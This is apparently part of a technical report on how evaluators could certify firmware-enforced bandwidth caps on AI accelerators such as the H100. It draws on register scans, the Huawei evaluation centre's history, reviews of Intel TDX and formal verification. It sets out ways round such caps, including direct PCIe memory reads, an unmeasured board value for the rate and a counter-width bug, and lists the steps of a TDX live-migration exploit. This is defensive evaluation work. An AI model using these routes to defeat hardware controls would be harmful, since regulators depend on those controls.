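The GSP's firmware arrives with the host driver, which creates two difficulties. First, the operator can't alter the firmware, because the chip checks its signature, but can choose when to install a new driver. A routine driver update can replace the certified firmware on thousands of chips in an afternoon. Second, the driver calculates some of the values the chip uses. According to Gu and colleagues, it calculates how much protected memory the firmware needs and puts the sizes in a table, which the GSP's first-stage loader reads when it sets the memory aside. An evaluator would have to find out what the loader does when a modified driver supplies a size that is far too small.

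Settings can be stored outside the GPU chip. On the H100, the setting that selects confidential or ordinary mode can be in a separate memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. If a certificate depends on the firewall that confidential mode turns on, the mode setting belongs in the trusted base and must appear in the attestation report.

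### What outsiders learned about the H100

Gu and colleagues did much of this work for the H100. They had source code for parts of NVIDIA's driver but not for the GPU's firmware, so their study shows roughly how far an evaluator could get with public material alone. They instrumented the open parts of the driver and observed the closed parts indirectly by loading modified libraries ahead of them. They then sorted the traffic between host and GPU into six kinds of path, investigated each, and recorded whether they had confirmed a leak, suspected a minor one, seen no problem or been unable to tell.

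To find out what the firewall hides, researchers wrote a program that read every register address visible to the host. On the H100, these addresses span 16 megabytes, so reading every four bytes took 4,194,304 reads per scan. They ran the scan in both modes.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% (about 333,000) | 0.02% (1,042) |
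| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly hides most of the registers, but the figure of 1,042 is only a starting point for an evaluator. The firewall returns zero for a blocked address, so a zero may mean a hidden register, an empty address or a visible register that happens to contain zero. The scan also only read the registers, so it doesn't show how many the host can write, and it is the writable registers that put a bandwidth cap at risk. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why managing the GPU requires them.

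They also recorded the commands that the driver sends to the GSP and decoded 1,588 command types, using encodings from NVIDIA's software development kit. Software outside the GPU can ask the GSP to carry out any of these commands, so anyone evaluating a limiter on the GSP has to show that none of them can change the limit, refill the bucket or stop the limiter. The encodings help identify the commands, but the commands' full effects depend on closed firmware.

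In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the chip but leaves the message queue's bookkeeping data, including its pointers, unencrypted. An attacker on the host could alter the pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. If a command sets the cap after each start, dropping it might leave the chip uncapped. The safe design is a limiter that starts at the lowest cap and raises it only with permission.

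The study assumes that the customer's virtual machine, where the driver runs, is trustworthy, but a regulator may not be able to assume this. Whoever controls the driver also holds the encryption keys and can send commands normally, without attacking the queue. An evaluator therefore can't count the encryption as protection for the cap.

Much remained unknown, including the handoff from the GSP to SEC2. The researchers also could not judge the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, because its main software is closed, so they offer only a reasoned guess about how it protects data. For a bandwidth cap, the largest gap is NVLink. Their machine had eight H100s, but confidential mode on it did not support several GPUs together, so they gave the virtual machine a single GPU. All six paths run between the host and that GPU. Outsiders would have to start almost from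 scratch on the links that a cap is mainly meant to limit.

### Where to put the limit

The size of the list depends a great deal on where the vendor places the limit.

| Place | What the evaluator has to check | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fixed in silicon | The chip's layout and a sample of finished chips | Firmware can't undo it if the circuits take no orders from firmware | Takes years; nobody can correct a mistake in chips already sold |
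| Security-processor firmware | A closed program, its boot code and the circuits it controls | Can be out of reach of bugs in the main firmware | Has to control the links through other circuits |
| Main control firmware | A large closed program, every host command and all code with higher privilege | The vendor can send it to chips already in use | Changes with driver releases |
| Host software | The host's processor, its protected environment and the driver | Third parties can write it quickly | The operator can run something else |
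| A separate device that carries all traffic | The device, its enclosure and the absence of any other path | The accelerator can stay a closed box | Has to keep up with the traffic |

### Limits fixed in silicon

The best-known chips with a reduced chip-to-chip rate are the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA made for China after the United States restricted chip exports partly based on that rate in October 2022. Both had 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. NVIDIA told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit, but it does not appear to have published how it limited the rate.

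The A800 and H800, which the United States added to its export controls in October 2023, have an NVLink bandwidth of 400 GB/s. Each link carries 50 GB/s, so that figure corresponds to eight working links, compared with 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100. NVIDIA could have disabled the other links permanently with fuses, or it could have used firmware that only ever starts eight. An evaluator would need to know which, because fuses would leave little else to check, whereas a firmware limit would require checking the whole boot chain.

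Current proposals would do more than lower a chip's top communication speed. Ansari describes one that would hold traffic below 1 GB/s outside an approved group of chips while leaving it fast inside. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Ansari rates such limits "speculative" when built into chips and near-term when imposed by outside infrastructure. The A800 and H800 are only partial precedents, because their cap applied to every connection and the chip didn't have to identify its partners.

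Petrie's distributed security blocks are also a silicon design, and they appeal to an evaluator because they leave so much out of the trusted base. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes blocks that each start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. Each block lets its piece of essential logic run only after checking a licence signed for a random number that the block generated itself. Another part of the chip, perhaps an ordinary control processor, collects the random numbers and brings back the licences. Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, because that part, if compromised, could delay a licence but could not forge one. The vendor could therefore rewrite all the firmware without weakening the licence check.

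The evaluator now has to check the chip's layout, because an attacker might write a program that uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes an audit to show that several blocks guard every computing and data-routing path. He also proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips, in case somebody changed the design during manufacture. Both jobs are substantial on a modern accelerator, and a firmware hash doesn't help with either. The blocks also work only as an on/off switch, so a cap on bytes per second would need another circuit to count the bytes.

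Changing the leading accelerator designs would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for the redesign and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old generation to drop out of frontier AI development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start.

### Limits in firmware

Firmware is quicker. The most developed public design is for licences, not bandwidth, but it shows which hardware any firmware limit needs. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sketches the simplest version of offline licensing that he thinks useful and leaves open which chip would run it. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a number and grants an allowance of clock cycles. His example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 GHz. The firmware then works as follows:

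1. After secure boot it looks for a licence in storage. It accepts a licence only if the file names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds none, it asks for a licence and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for the next licence.

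The licence file can be kept in ordinary storage, because any edit would invalidate its signature. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware image, so the firmware hash covers it. The record of used licences needs stronger protection, because an operator who restored an old copy could reuse a licence indefinitely. Petrie suggests keeping the record in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits free. If each licence used up one fuse, weekly licences over five years would need about 260. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number at every start and accept only a licence signed for that number. This needs no protected record, but the chip has to wait for the regulator at every restart.

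Petrie rates three hardware features as highly important: verification of firmware signatures, protection against loading older firmware, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. He gives medium importance to duplicate meters, protection against physical tampering, and attestation of the lowest permitted firmware version and of licence use. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure permanent memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has all three highly important features, though he can't tell how much of that memory is free.

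On this basis, Petrie thinks a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six. He expects the job to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. These are rough guesses by someone without access to the chip's design, and they leave out the parts an evaluator would most want to see. Petrie notes that an operator might find a way to use the chip that avoids the meter checks, or might disable whatever halts the chip, but he says only that the defence of the halting mechanism depends on the implementation. The evaluator's list for this design would have blank entries where the firmware has to act on the hardware. The same entries would be blank for a RAND version, described by Ansari, that slows the chip to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence expires.

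A vendor who chooses firmware still has to decide which processor runs it. The GSP can observe the most because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, it has access to everything in the GPU. But running the limiter there exposes it to those 1,588 command types and to every bug in a large program. A security processor would be less exposed, but SEC2, the one on the H100, also accepts work from the driver and from ordinary customer programs. A vendor could also split the job. Security firmware would write the limit into a register at start-up and lock it until the next reset, and a circuit would do the metering. A fault in the GSP's main program then couldn't raise the limit, provided that the lock works and the main program can't bypass the circuit.

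### Host software and the interlock

Outsiders can build a limit fastest in host software, because they need no changes from the chip vendor. But an operator can avoid the limit by running different software, so host software can't enforce it. Petrie and Aarne see host software as useful for domestic rules, where an operator would struggle to hide a serious effort at evasion, and for developing automated checks before moving them to dedicated hardware.

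Their preferred design for strong guarantees instead places a device, called an interlock, on the accelerator's main data path. It belongs to a family of designs known as flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and gives the guarantee processor direct access to everything that enters and leaves the accelerator. A bandwidth cap enforced there wouldn't depend on the GSP, its firmware or the 1,042 registers, because the data would have to pass through the interlock whatever happened inside the accelerator. Because the device can be small and its design open, an evaluator could examine it in full, and the same design could serve accelerators from several vendors.

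The evaluator has to show that every link passes through the interlock and that nobody can open the enclosure around both parts and solder a bypass, because all of this depends on data having no other way out. The design also has to handle heavy traffic. The interlock could sit on the accelerator chip, beside it, inside its memory, or further away as a relay or switch. The closer it is to the computing circuits, the more data it has to carry. At the H100's memory, that is about 3,000 GB/s, more than three times NVLink's capacity. If the device also encrypts data for approved partners, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take work equal to about 3 per cent of the H100's computing capacity, and they suggest dedicated circuits for it. Any network switch that adds up data in transit would also need a guarantee processor, since it has to decrypt the data to add it.

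A cheaper option is to turn the network card into the interlock. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, they handle up to 100 GB/s, and operators can swap them without touching the accelerator. But only traffic between servers or racks passes through the card, so it would miss NVLink traffic between neighbouring GPUs. It would therefore suit a limit around a whole pod, like the one Scher and Thiergart propose, but could not enforce the example's cap on a single chip. Large cloud companies often have their own network hardware, and Petrie and Aarne concede that replacing it would be costly.

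### The example limiter's list

The example limiter runs on the GSP, so its list is long even in outline. Suppose that the vendor gives the evaluator internal documents, and that the chip's copy engines, the circuits that move blocks of data, wait for the limiter's approval before they send anything over NVLink or PCIe. The first pass might produce these entries:

| Entry | How it could break the cap | Does attestation cover it? |
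|---|---|---|
| Limiter code in the GSP's main program | It contains the rule itself | Yes, in the firmware hash H |
| Firmware with higher privilege | It could overwrite the token count | Yes, if the chip measures every image |
| Circuit that makes copy engines wait | A fault would release blocks early | No |
| Clock and power-management settings | A faster clock refills the bucket too soon | Partly: the firmware, not every setting |
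| Registers that the host can write | One might switch the waiting off | No |
| Debug tokens | The holder could stop the limiter | Yes, if the report shows their use |
| Limit R and bucket size B | A higher value raises the cap | To be traced |
| Reads of GPU memory by other devices | Data leaves without a copy engine | No |

The last entry comes from considering how a byte could leave without the GPU sending it. As Petrie and Aarne mention, NVIDIA lets other PCIe devices, such as network cards, read a GPU's memory directly. The other device does the copying instead of the GPU's copy engines, so the transfer doesn't need the limiter's approval and no tokens leave the bucket. If half of PCIe's 128 GB/s is outgoing capacity, up to 64 GB/s could leave by this path, more than six times the cap, and the limiter would record none of it.

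The vendor could meter bytes at the PCIe connection itself, regardless of what started the transfer, or it could block reads by other devices. NVIDIA's current confidential mode already blocks these reads, so a certificate could require that mode and have the attestation report show that it is on. Leaving the path open and listing it as an exception would be honest, but it would make the cap nearly useless.

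The entry for R and B takes longer to trace. The certificate covers a settings hash C, and the evaluator finds R = 9 GB/s in the settings file that C covers, as the vendor said. But the code that loads the file then checks a small memory chip on the circuit board for board-specific corrections, and uses any value for R it finds there instead. The AI chip doesn't measure this memory, so an operator who writes 90 GB/s into it raises the cap tenfold while H and C still match the certificate. An evaluator would find this by tracing where the running limiter gets R, but not by only comparing the settings file with the certificate.

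The simplest fix is to write R and B into the firmware as constants. H then covers them, but every change requires new firmware and a new evaluation. A more flexible fix is to have the chip measure the values the limiter has loaded, after any corrections, so that C matches the values in force. But R can still change after the measurement if any other entry on the list can write to the GSP's memory while the limiter runs, so the evaluator has to trace each of those entries too.

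## Reading the firmware from source code or from the binary

To trace where the running limiter gets its value of R, an evaluator has to read the code that loads it, either as source code or as a binary. If the vendor provides the source, the evaluator has the programmers' comments and variable names as a guide, but must also show that this source produces the binary whose hash the chips report. If the vendor refuses, the evaluator reads the binary itself, which is much slower but doesn't require that extra step.

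### From source code to the hash

The missing link in the first case is binary equivalence. The evaluator establishes it by building the firmware again:

1. The vendor hands over the complete source code, including libraries from other companies, along with the build scripts and the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, known together as the toolchain.
2. The evaluator installs all this on a clean machine that the vendor doesn't control, and compiles the firmware.
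3. The evaluator takes the firmware file that the vendor ships and removes the vendor's signature, which the evaluator can't reproduce.
4. The evaluator compares the two files byte by byte, tracks down the cause of any difference, and either explains it or removes it and builds again.

If the files match, the evaluator can check which bytes the chip includes in its own measurement, then write the hash of the shipped file on the certificate.

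A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same steps gets an identical file. Ordinary toolchains often fail this test for trivial reasons. Many compilers write the date, or the name of the folder that held the source, into their output. Some tools process files in whatever order the disk lists them, or split the work among processor cores and assemble the pieces in the order they finish. The evaluator then gets a different hash and cannot tell from it whether the difference lies in a date or in the limiter. Developers can prevent most of these differences by fixing the date, sorting the files and starting every build from the same clean machine image.

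Even if the vendor's build and the evaluator's match exactly, a tampered compiler could have inserted the same hidden code into both. Building the compiler itself from source with an unrelated second compiler makes this attack much harder.

### The UK's Huawei centre

The UK government learned how long this can take from its experience with telephone equipment. In November 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an arrangement with the government to manage the risks of using its products in British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported on the centre each year.

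According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei accredited the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code, and staff could set up copies of operators' networks there. Staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get, and the board described the pool of suitable people as small. The centre employed 38 people at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations and three evaluations of whole deployments that year.

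Despite this, showing that the source matched the binaries took most of a decade.

| Year | Progress on binary equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei has been sending only part of the source code, for the features that UK operators bought |
| 2016 | Huawei commits to delivering all the code and the build environments |
| 2017–18 | Huawei sends the code again, and every new package is larger. One of four pilot products, a broadband head end, builds repeatably |
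| 2018 | No UK operator can install that build, because it depends on other software versions that they don't have. The checks on pilots for 4G radio, the 4G core network and optical transmission remain unfinished |
| 2019 | The centre has verified eight product builds |
| 2020 | Eight builds meet the NCSC's criteria, and Huawei promises equivalence for all official releases sold to UK carriers from December |

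Dates in files were only one of the causes. Huawei's engineers started builds on machines that still held source code and other files from earlier builds. Some of their tools were long out of support, some gave different output from the same input, and some optimised the code differently depending on a machine setting. Components with the same version number differed significantly. In 2019 the board doubted that the equivalence work was worth continuing with such a build process, and the NCSC and the centre agreed that it would be better to redesign the process from scratch. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) still called equivalence a "bespoke project" that Huawei did specially for the UK, and the NCSC did not expect it to last.

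A regulator of accelerators could avoid much of this by requiring a reproducible build before a vendor ships its first certified version. The NCSC thought that a modern engineering process links source to binary as a side effect, so a vendor that can't show the link may not know its own product well.

The centre also had to analyse multiple versions of the same product. In 2019 it analysed five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, treating each as a separate body of code because the patches between them were so large. Huawei said that all five came from one global product line, but the board saw no evidence for this and so could not rely on anyone else's analysis. Certifying accelerator firmware would raise the same problem if a vendor prepared special builds for large customers.

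### What the Huawei centre found, and what it would not assure

The centre compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station to see whether the company's code was improving. The older version contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The newer one had improved to six copies, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

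A second finding matters more for anyone relying on source code alone. Huawei's coding rules required safe memory-copying functions, which check that the data will fit. The centre analysed the compiled binary of a circuit board that handles outside traffic and counted over 5,000 calls to safe copying functions and over 600 to unsafe ones. In the source, it found definitions that turned a safe function's name into a call to the unsafe one, so a reviewer reading the main code would have seen only the safe name. The oversight board wrote that some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

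Patches needed reviewing too. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed networks. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off a set of protective checks. A command like that would defeat a bandwidth cap, and an evaluator who had certified the earlier version and checked only that the reported bugs were gone would miss it.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. In 2018 the board reduced this to "limited assurance", mainly because nobody could trace the examined source code to the running binaries. Assurance remained limited even after eight builds had passed, because of the code's poor quality. The 2019 report states that linking source to binary confers no assurance of quality or security. The board would vouch for the centre's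 competence and independence, and it thought operators could manage the risks of installed equipment because the UK by then knew the defects fairly well. It would not vouch for the long term and expected new products to be harder to manage. The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

Huawei said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that it had set aside an initial $2 billion to improve its software engineering. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the company fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but the code showed no overall improvement. US trade sanctions had also forced Huawei to replace components, and the NCSC worried that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. In July 2020 it advised operators to stop buying them. The centre's knowledge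 was specific to particular hardware, so part of it went out of date when the hardware changed. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* points out that the government has published no annual report since 2021, so the results for later builds are not public.

The centre judged whether a company's products were safe enough for national networks, which is a broader task than certifying a property. It did not have to show that a particular function always behaved in a particular way. Its experience is strong evidence of how much work it takes to establish the first claim in a certificate, which links the hash to the code, but weaker evidence about the other claims.

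### Working from the binary

An evaluator without source code starts with disassembly, which translates the numbers in the binary back into the processor's instructions. This is mostly mechanical and recovers exactly what the processor will do, but not the comments or the names of functions and variables, which the compiler normally discards. A disassembler can also mistake stored data for code, and it may fail to identify which code runs next when the program calculates a jump's destination while running. These problems make it harder for the evaluator to find every routine that can release a block.

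Decompilation goes a step further and reconstructs something like the original source. Suppose the limiter's central lines in C, the language of most firmware, are these:

```
if (block->size <= tokens) {
    tokens -= block->size;
    release(block);
}
```

A decompiler might produce:

```
if (*(uint *)(a1 + 8) <= DAT_00014c20) {
    DAT_00014c20 -= *(uint *)(a1 + 8);
    FUN_00008f30(a1);
}
```

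The binary preserves the firmware's logic but usually not its names. The evaluator has to work out, for example, that the value at address 14c20 is the token count and that function 8f30 releases a block, then look for all other code that uses either. The decompiler infers types, such as whether a number can be negative, from how the code uses them, and it can get them wrong. Hardware registers appear as bare addresses, so without the vendor's documentation the evaluator can't tell whether a write to one opens a link or does something irrelevant.

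The third technique, symbolic execution, answers specific questions about code. A program runs the limiter with an unknown token count T and an unknown block size S, instead of specific numbers, and records the conditions that lead down each path. On the path that releases a block, the condition is that S is at most T. A solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying such conditions, can then search for values that reach the release with too few tokens. If it finds some, the evaluator has a concrete example of the failure. The method is hard to scale, since a routine with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion paths. The evaluator also has to describe how the hardware behaves, and errors in that description can make the answer wrong. For a small enough routine, careful symbolic execution can become a formal proof about the binary, which the next section covers.

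All three techniques need readable instructions. If a vendor encrypts its firmware so that only the chip can decrypt it, the evaluator can hash the file and check its signature but learn nothing about its contents. Encrypting one component can be enough to block an evaluation. If the GSP's main program were readable but the higher-privilege code were not, the evaluator could study the limiter in full and still not know whether the hidden code overwrites the token count. The vendor would have to supply a decrypted copy and a way to encrypt it again, so that the evaluator could check that the result matches the shipped file.

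The advantage of working from the binary is that the evaluator reads the code the chip runs, after compilation and after any misleading definitions have taken effect. The Huawei centre did this when it counted unsafe calls. An evaluator with both source and binary would benefit from reading the limiter in both.

### What expert reviewers find

Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, reviewed a target that was much easier to review than Huawei's. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, a small block that chip makers build into a larger chip to check firmware and prove the chip's identity. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group, which assigned two consultants for a total of 30 person-days, with two more in support. They had all the source code and could consult the circuit designs, but they had to work from an outdated version of one specification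 because only members of the standards group that wrote it could see the current draft.

The consultants found a high-risk flaw in the code that checks firmware. A malicious chip surrounding Caliptra could interfere with the hashing circuit so that Caliptra verified a clean file and then ran a different one. On a chip with such a flaw, a regulator could not conclude from a good firmware hash that the certified firmware was running. Other flaws let an attacker affect the recorded measurements or block the service, and many were minor. Caliptra's developers fixed everything within weeks, and the consultants found one new problem while checking the fixes.

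The consultants also ran out of time. Caliptra's firmware uses Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors except in passages the programmer marks as "unsafe". The firmware had hundreds of these passages, too many to cover, so the consultants concentrated on those an outsider could reach.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) has had more attention. It protects a customer's virtual machine from the operator of the computer, much as the H100's confidential mode does, and Intel supplies the software module at its centre. Three outside teams have reviewed it with Intel's help:

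- Google Project Zero (2023), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, worked with Google Cloud on the source code of version 1.0 before its release and reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities. Popular Science puts the number of potential lines of attack that they identified at 81. Only two of the ten were memory errors, according to SecurityWeek, and mistakes in logic were the most common kind.
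- Microsoft examined version 1.5 before its release. Intel describes several months of work on the design and code, followed by a joint hackathon, and the Intel report on the review lists six vulnerabilities.
- Google returned to version 1.5 in 2025. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, a team of five, found five vulnerabilities. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, writing for Intel, gives the duration as five months and counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

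Google had also reviewed the firmware of AMD's secure processor with AMD's cooperation, and published the results in 2022.

The worst flaw from 2025 allowed the operator of a computer to take over a protected virtual machine completely, and it was in the production release. It arose in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one computer to another. The attack went like this:

1. The receiving computer starts importing the virtual machine's settings, which include a flag that forbids debugging, and interrupts the import partway.
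2. It calls another command, meant for creating new virtual machines, with debugging switched on and a second value deliberately wrong.
3. The TDX module sets the debugging flag, then notices the wrong value and returns an error, but leaves the flag as it is.
4. The computer resumes the import. The module finishes without checking the flag again, and the operator can now read the virtual machine's memory.

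Each command checked its own inputs. The flaw appeared only when considering what one command could do in the middle of another, so a reviewer who checked commands one at a time could easily miss it. Microsoft's earlier review had also covered live migration. The code may have changed between the reviews, but their sequence gives little reason to think that any one of them found everything.

### Hunting for bugs and checking one property

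In all these reviews, the experts were mainly looking for bugs. They examined the parts where they expected flaws and reported what they found in the time they had. This is a good way to improve a product, but a certificate requires the evaluator to defend a claim about everything that could break the property, including in parts where nobody found a flaw. A single overlooked path that breaks the property makes the claim false. NCC Group warns in its report that it does not guarantee that its findings will prevent future breaches, which is reasonable for a bug hunt but would be out of place on a certificate.

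Checking one property, however, is a smaller task than a general security review. An evaluator of the example limiter can ignore a flaw that lets one customer read another's data, provided that it gives nobody a way to write to the limiter's memory. Some of NCC Group's objectives were already single properties, such as that measurements "cannot be silently dropped". A reviewer with only one such objective could spend the 30 days on it and then list which code they had examined, which they had ruled out and why.

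For the example limiter, the evaluator's checklist for the code itself might read:

1. How wide is each number, can it be negative, and what happens at its largest and smallest values?
2. Does every path to the release function pass through the comparison? Are there other writes to the register that starts a transfer?
3. Can anything interrupt the limiter between comparing and subtracting? Suppose the bucket holds 1 GB and two blocks of 0.8 GB arrive together. If the limiter compares both before subtracting either, 1.6 GB leaves. The count then falls to minus 0.6 GB, which a 32-bit number that can't be negative stores as 3.69 GB of fresh tokens.
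4. Where does the block's size come from? If the host's driver supplies it, can the driver announce 1 KB and send 1 GB?
5. If the chip rejects a command to change the limit, does it leave every value as it was? The TDX flaw came from a rejected command that didn't.
6. Does any command, debug option or build setting turn the check off, as Huawei's patch did with its own protections?
7. Do the names in the source mean what they appear to mean once the compiler has applied every definition?

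Asking the first question would catch a flaw that is easy to introduce and hard to notice. Suppose the firmware computes the token count as the difference between two running totals, bytes credited to the bucket and bytes sent by the chip. Whenever a block is waiting, the firmware adds newly credited bytes to the first total, caps the difference at 1 GB and compares it with the block's size. The total of bytes sent is a 32-bit number, so it wraps to zero after reaching 4,294,967,295, which takes 0.43 seconds at 10 GB/s.

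While both totals are 32-bit numbers, wrapping does no harm, because subtracting one from the other still gives the right answer, just as the time from 11 o'clock to 2 o'clock is three hours. If a programmer widens the earned total to 64 bits, perhaps to tidy up the code, but forgets the sent total, the sent total drops to zero at every wrap while the earned total stays high. The chip then appears to have 4.29 GB more tokens than it should. The code trims this to 1 GB, so the operator gets a full bucket without earning it, and the chip has to earn only 3.29 GB for every 4.29 GB it sends. At the repaired refill rate of 9 GB/s that takes about 0.37 seconds, so the chip can sustain roughly 11.7 GB/s, which breaks the certified cap of 10 GB in any second. Without the trimming, each wrap would restore the tokens for everything sent since the last one, and there would be no cap.

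Mistakes of this kind are common in real firmware. The Huawei centre found extensive misuse of number sizes and signs in the 4G base station, including in calculations of limits. One of the five TDX vulnerabilities of 2025 was an integer underflow, in which a subtraction goes below zero and produces a huge number. It let an attacker read up to 8 KB of the module's memory. The source code might declare the two totals in different files, but their widths are easy to see in the disassembly because the instructions that load a 32-bit number differ from those that load a 64-bit one.

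### What AI adds

Swidowski and colleagues also tested a language model, Google's Gemini, by having it search the TDX module's source code for places where a processor, guessing ahead at which instructions it will need, might read memory that it shouldn't. The model worked through 97 functions in around five hours, at about three minutes each. For each function, the researchers supplied only the relevant code and the matching pages of the specification, because the whole code base would not fit into the model's input.

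| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports from the model | about 200 |
| Left after three days of human sorting | 16 |
| Of these, already fixed by Intel | 9 |
| New, with an effect on security that Intel acknowledged | 5 |
| Exploitable only on different hardware | 2 |

Finding five new flaws with five hours of computing and three days of sorting is a good result. Intel assigned them three of the five vulnerability identifiers. Almost half of the 200 reports were duplicates. Tens of others flagged loop limits, which are hard to exploit in practice, and several arose because the model misunderstood which memory an attacker could already read. When the team asked for memory errors and logic mistakes instead, sorting true reports from false ones became the bottleneck. Many wrong reports contained mistakes that a human reviewer might also make, so they took a long time to dismiss, although the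 model sometimes missed a check right before the line it flagged. The researchers found it useful to have a fresh session of the model review each report, since a session that had reported a bug tended not to change its conclusion. They also ran Frama-C, a conventional analysis tool, on the module, and it raised several memory alarms, all of them false.

These figures show how many of the model's reports were right, but not how many flaws it missed, which is what matters for a certificate. An evaluator could measure the misses by planting known faults, such as a counter of the wrong width, in a copy of the firmware and counting how many the model finds. The figures also come from a 2025 model. Later models are stronger and accept more input, so they probably miss fewer flaws and raise fewer false alarms.

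The model also had source code. From a binary, it would have to work with decompiled text, which lacks the names and comments that explain a function's purpose. A model can considerably speed up the tedious work of proposing names and types for thousands of anonymous functions, and a person can check each proposal against the machine instructions. For the example limiter, a sensible use would be to have a model list every routine that might write to the token count, then check the list by other means.

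### Open firmware and the case for secrecy

If a vendor publishes its firmware source and the build is reproducible, a foreign government's own engineers can compile the code, compare the hash and read the limiter instead of relying on the evaluator's word. Different groups can also review the same code over time. Computer Weekly reported that Intel published the source code of the TDX module and its loader after Google's first review, and the 1.5 version that Google examined in 2025 was also public. Academic researchers have since published attacks on the module. Valamehr says Intel published the code because having more people look at a product makes it stronger.

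A vendor can publish some of its source code and still withhold a component that security depends on. Intel's MCHECK, for example, verifies that the computer's configuration is safe before TDX relies on it. Swidowski and colleagues describe it as undocumented, closed and complex, and they could not review it because Intel did not make the source available. On an accelerator, a vendor might offer to publish the limiter, perhaps a few hundred lines, and keep the rest of the GSP's firmware secret. Reviewers could then check the limiter's arithmetic, but most of the trusted base would remain closed, and that code can overwrite the token count.

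Vendors have serious reasons to keep firmware source code secret. Competitors would study the code that manages memory, power and links, because it reveals a good deal about how the chip works. Some of the code may belong to suppliers who have not agreed to publication. Publishing also helps attackers, at least for a while, because reading source is quicker than decompiling, so they can more easily find flaws that reviewers missed. Secrecy may not protect much against a determined state, which can decompile the binary or steal the source.

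The Huawei centre was a compromise. The vendor's code stayed inside a building that the vendor had approved, and cleared staff examined it there with scanning tools. The centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while the UK protected its own networks, as it did in 2019. For a time, a government agency that knows how to attack computers had details of a serious flaw that the manufacturer lacked. This risk would make an American chip maker hesitate to give a Chinese evaluation centre the same access, which the US government would probably forbid anyway.

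A domestic regulator with legal power over the vendor can settle for reading the source code at a secure site. A treaty partner would have to be allowed to bring its own engineers, toolchain and machine to the site, and the firmware they build there would have to have the same hash that the chips report. The engineers could then leave with only the hash and their notes on the limiter, without taking the source code.

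## Proving the enforcement logic correct

A reviewer could easily miss the 32-bit counter that raises the example limiter's sustained rate to 11.7 GB/s. Formal verification doesn't depend on a reviewer spotting such errors. An engineer writes down what the code must do, in a notation precise enough for a computer, and a program checks a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input, not just those someone tested.

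### How a proof about code works

The written statement is the specification. For a single routine it consists mostly of preconditions, which must be true when the routine starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it ends. An invariant is a condition that stays true however often the routine runs. Here is the example limiter with a specification, in simplified notation:

```
try_release(block, now)
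  requires  0 <= tokens <= B  and  last <= now
  ensures   0 <= tokens <= B
  ensures   sent + tokens <= old(sent + tokens) + R * (now - old(last))

    tokens = min(B, tokens + R * (now - last));
    last = now;
    if (block.size <= tokens) {
        tokens = tokens - block.size;
        sent = sent + block.size;
        release(block);
    }
```

Each call first credits tokens for the time that has passed between the previous call, `last`, and the current time, `now`. `old(...)` means the value at the start of the call. `sent` is a ghost variable that counts the bytes released since the chip started. It exists only in the proof, so it can grow without wrapping to zero. The condition on `tokens` is an invariant because it is both a precondition and a postcondition, so if it is true before the first call, it is true after every call.

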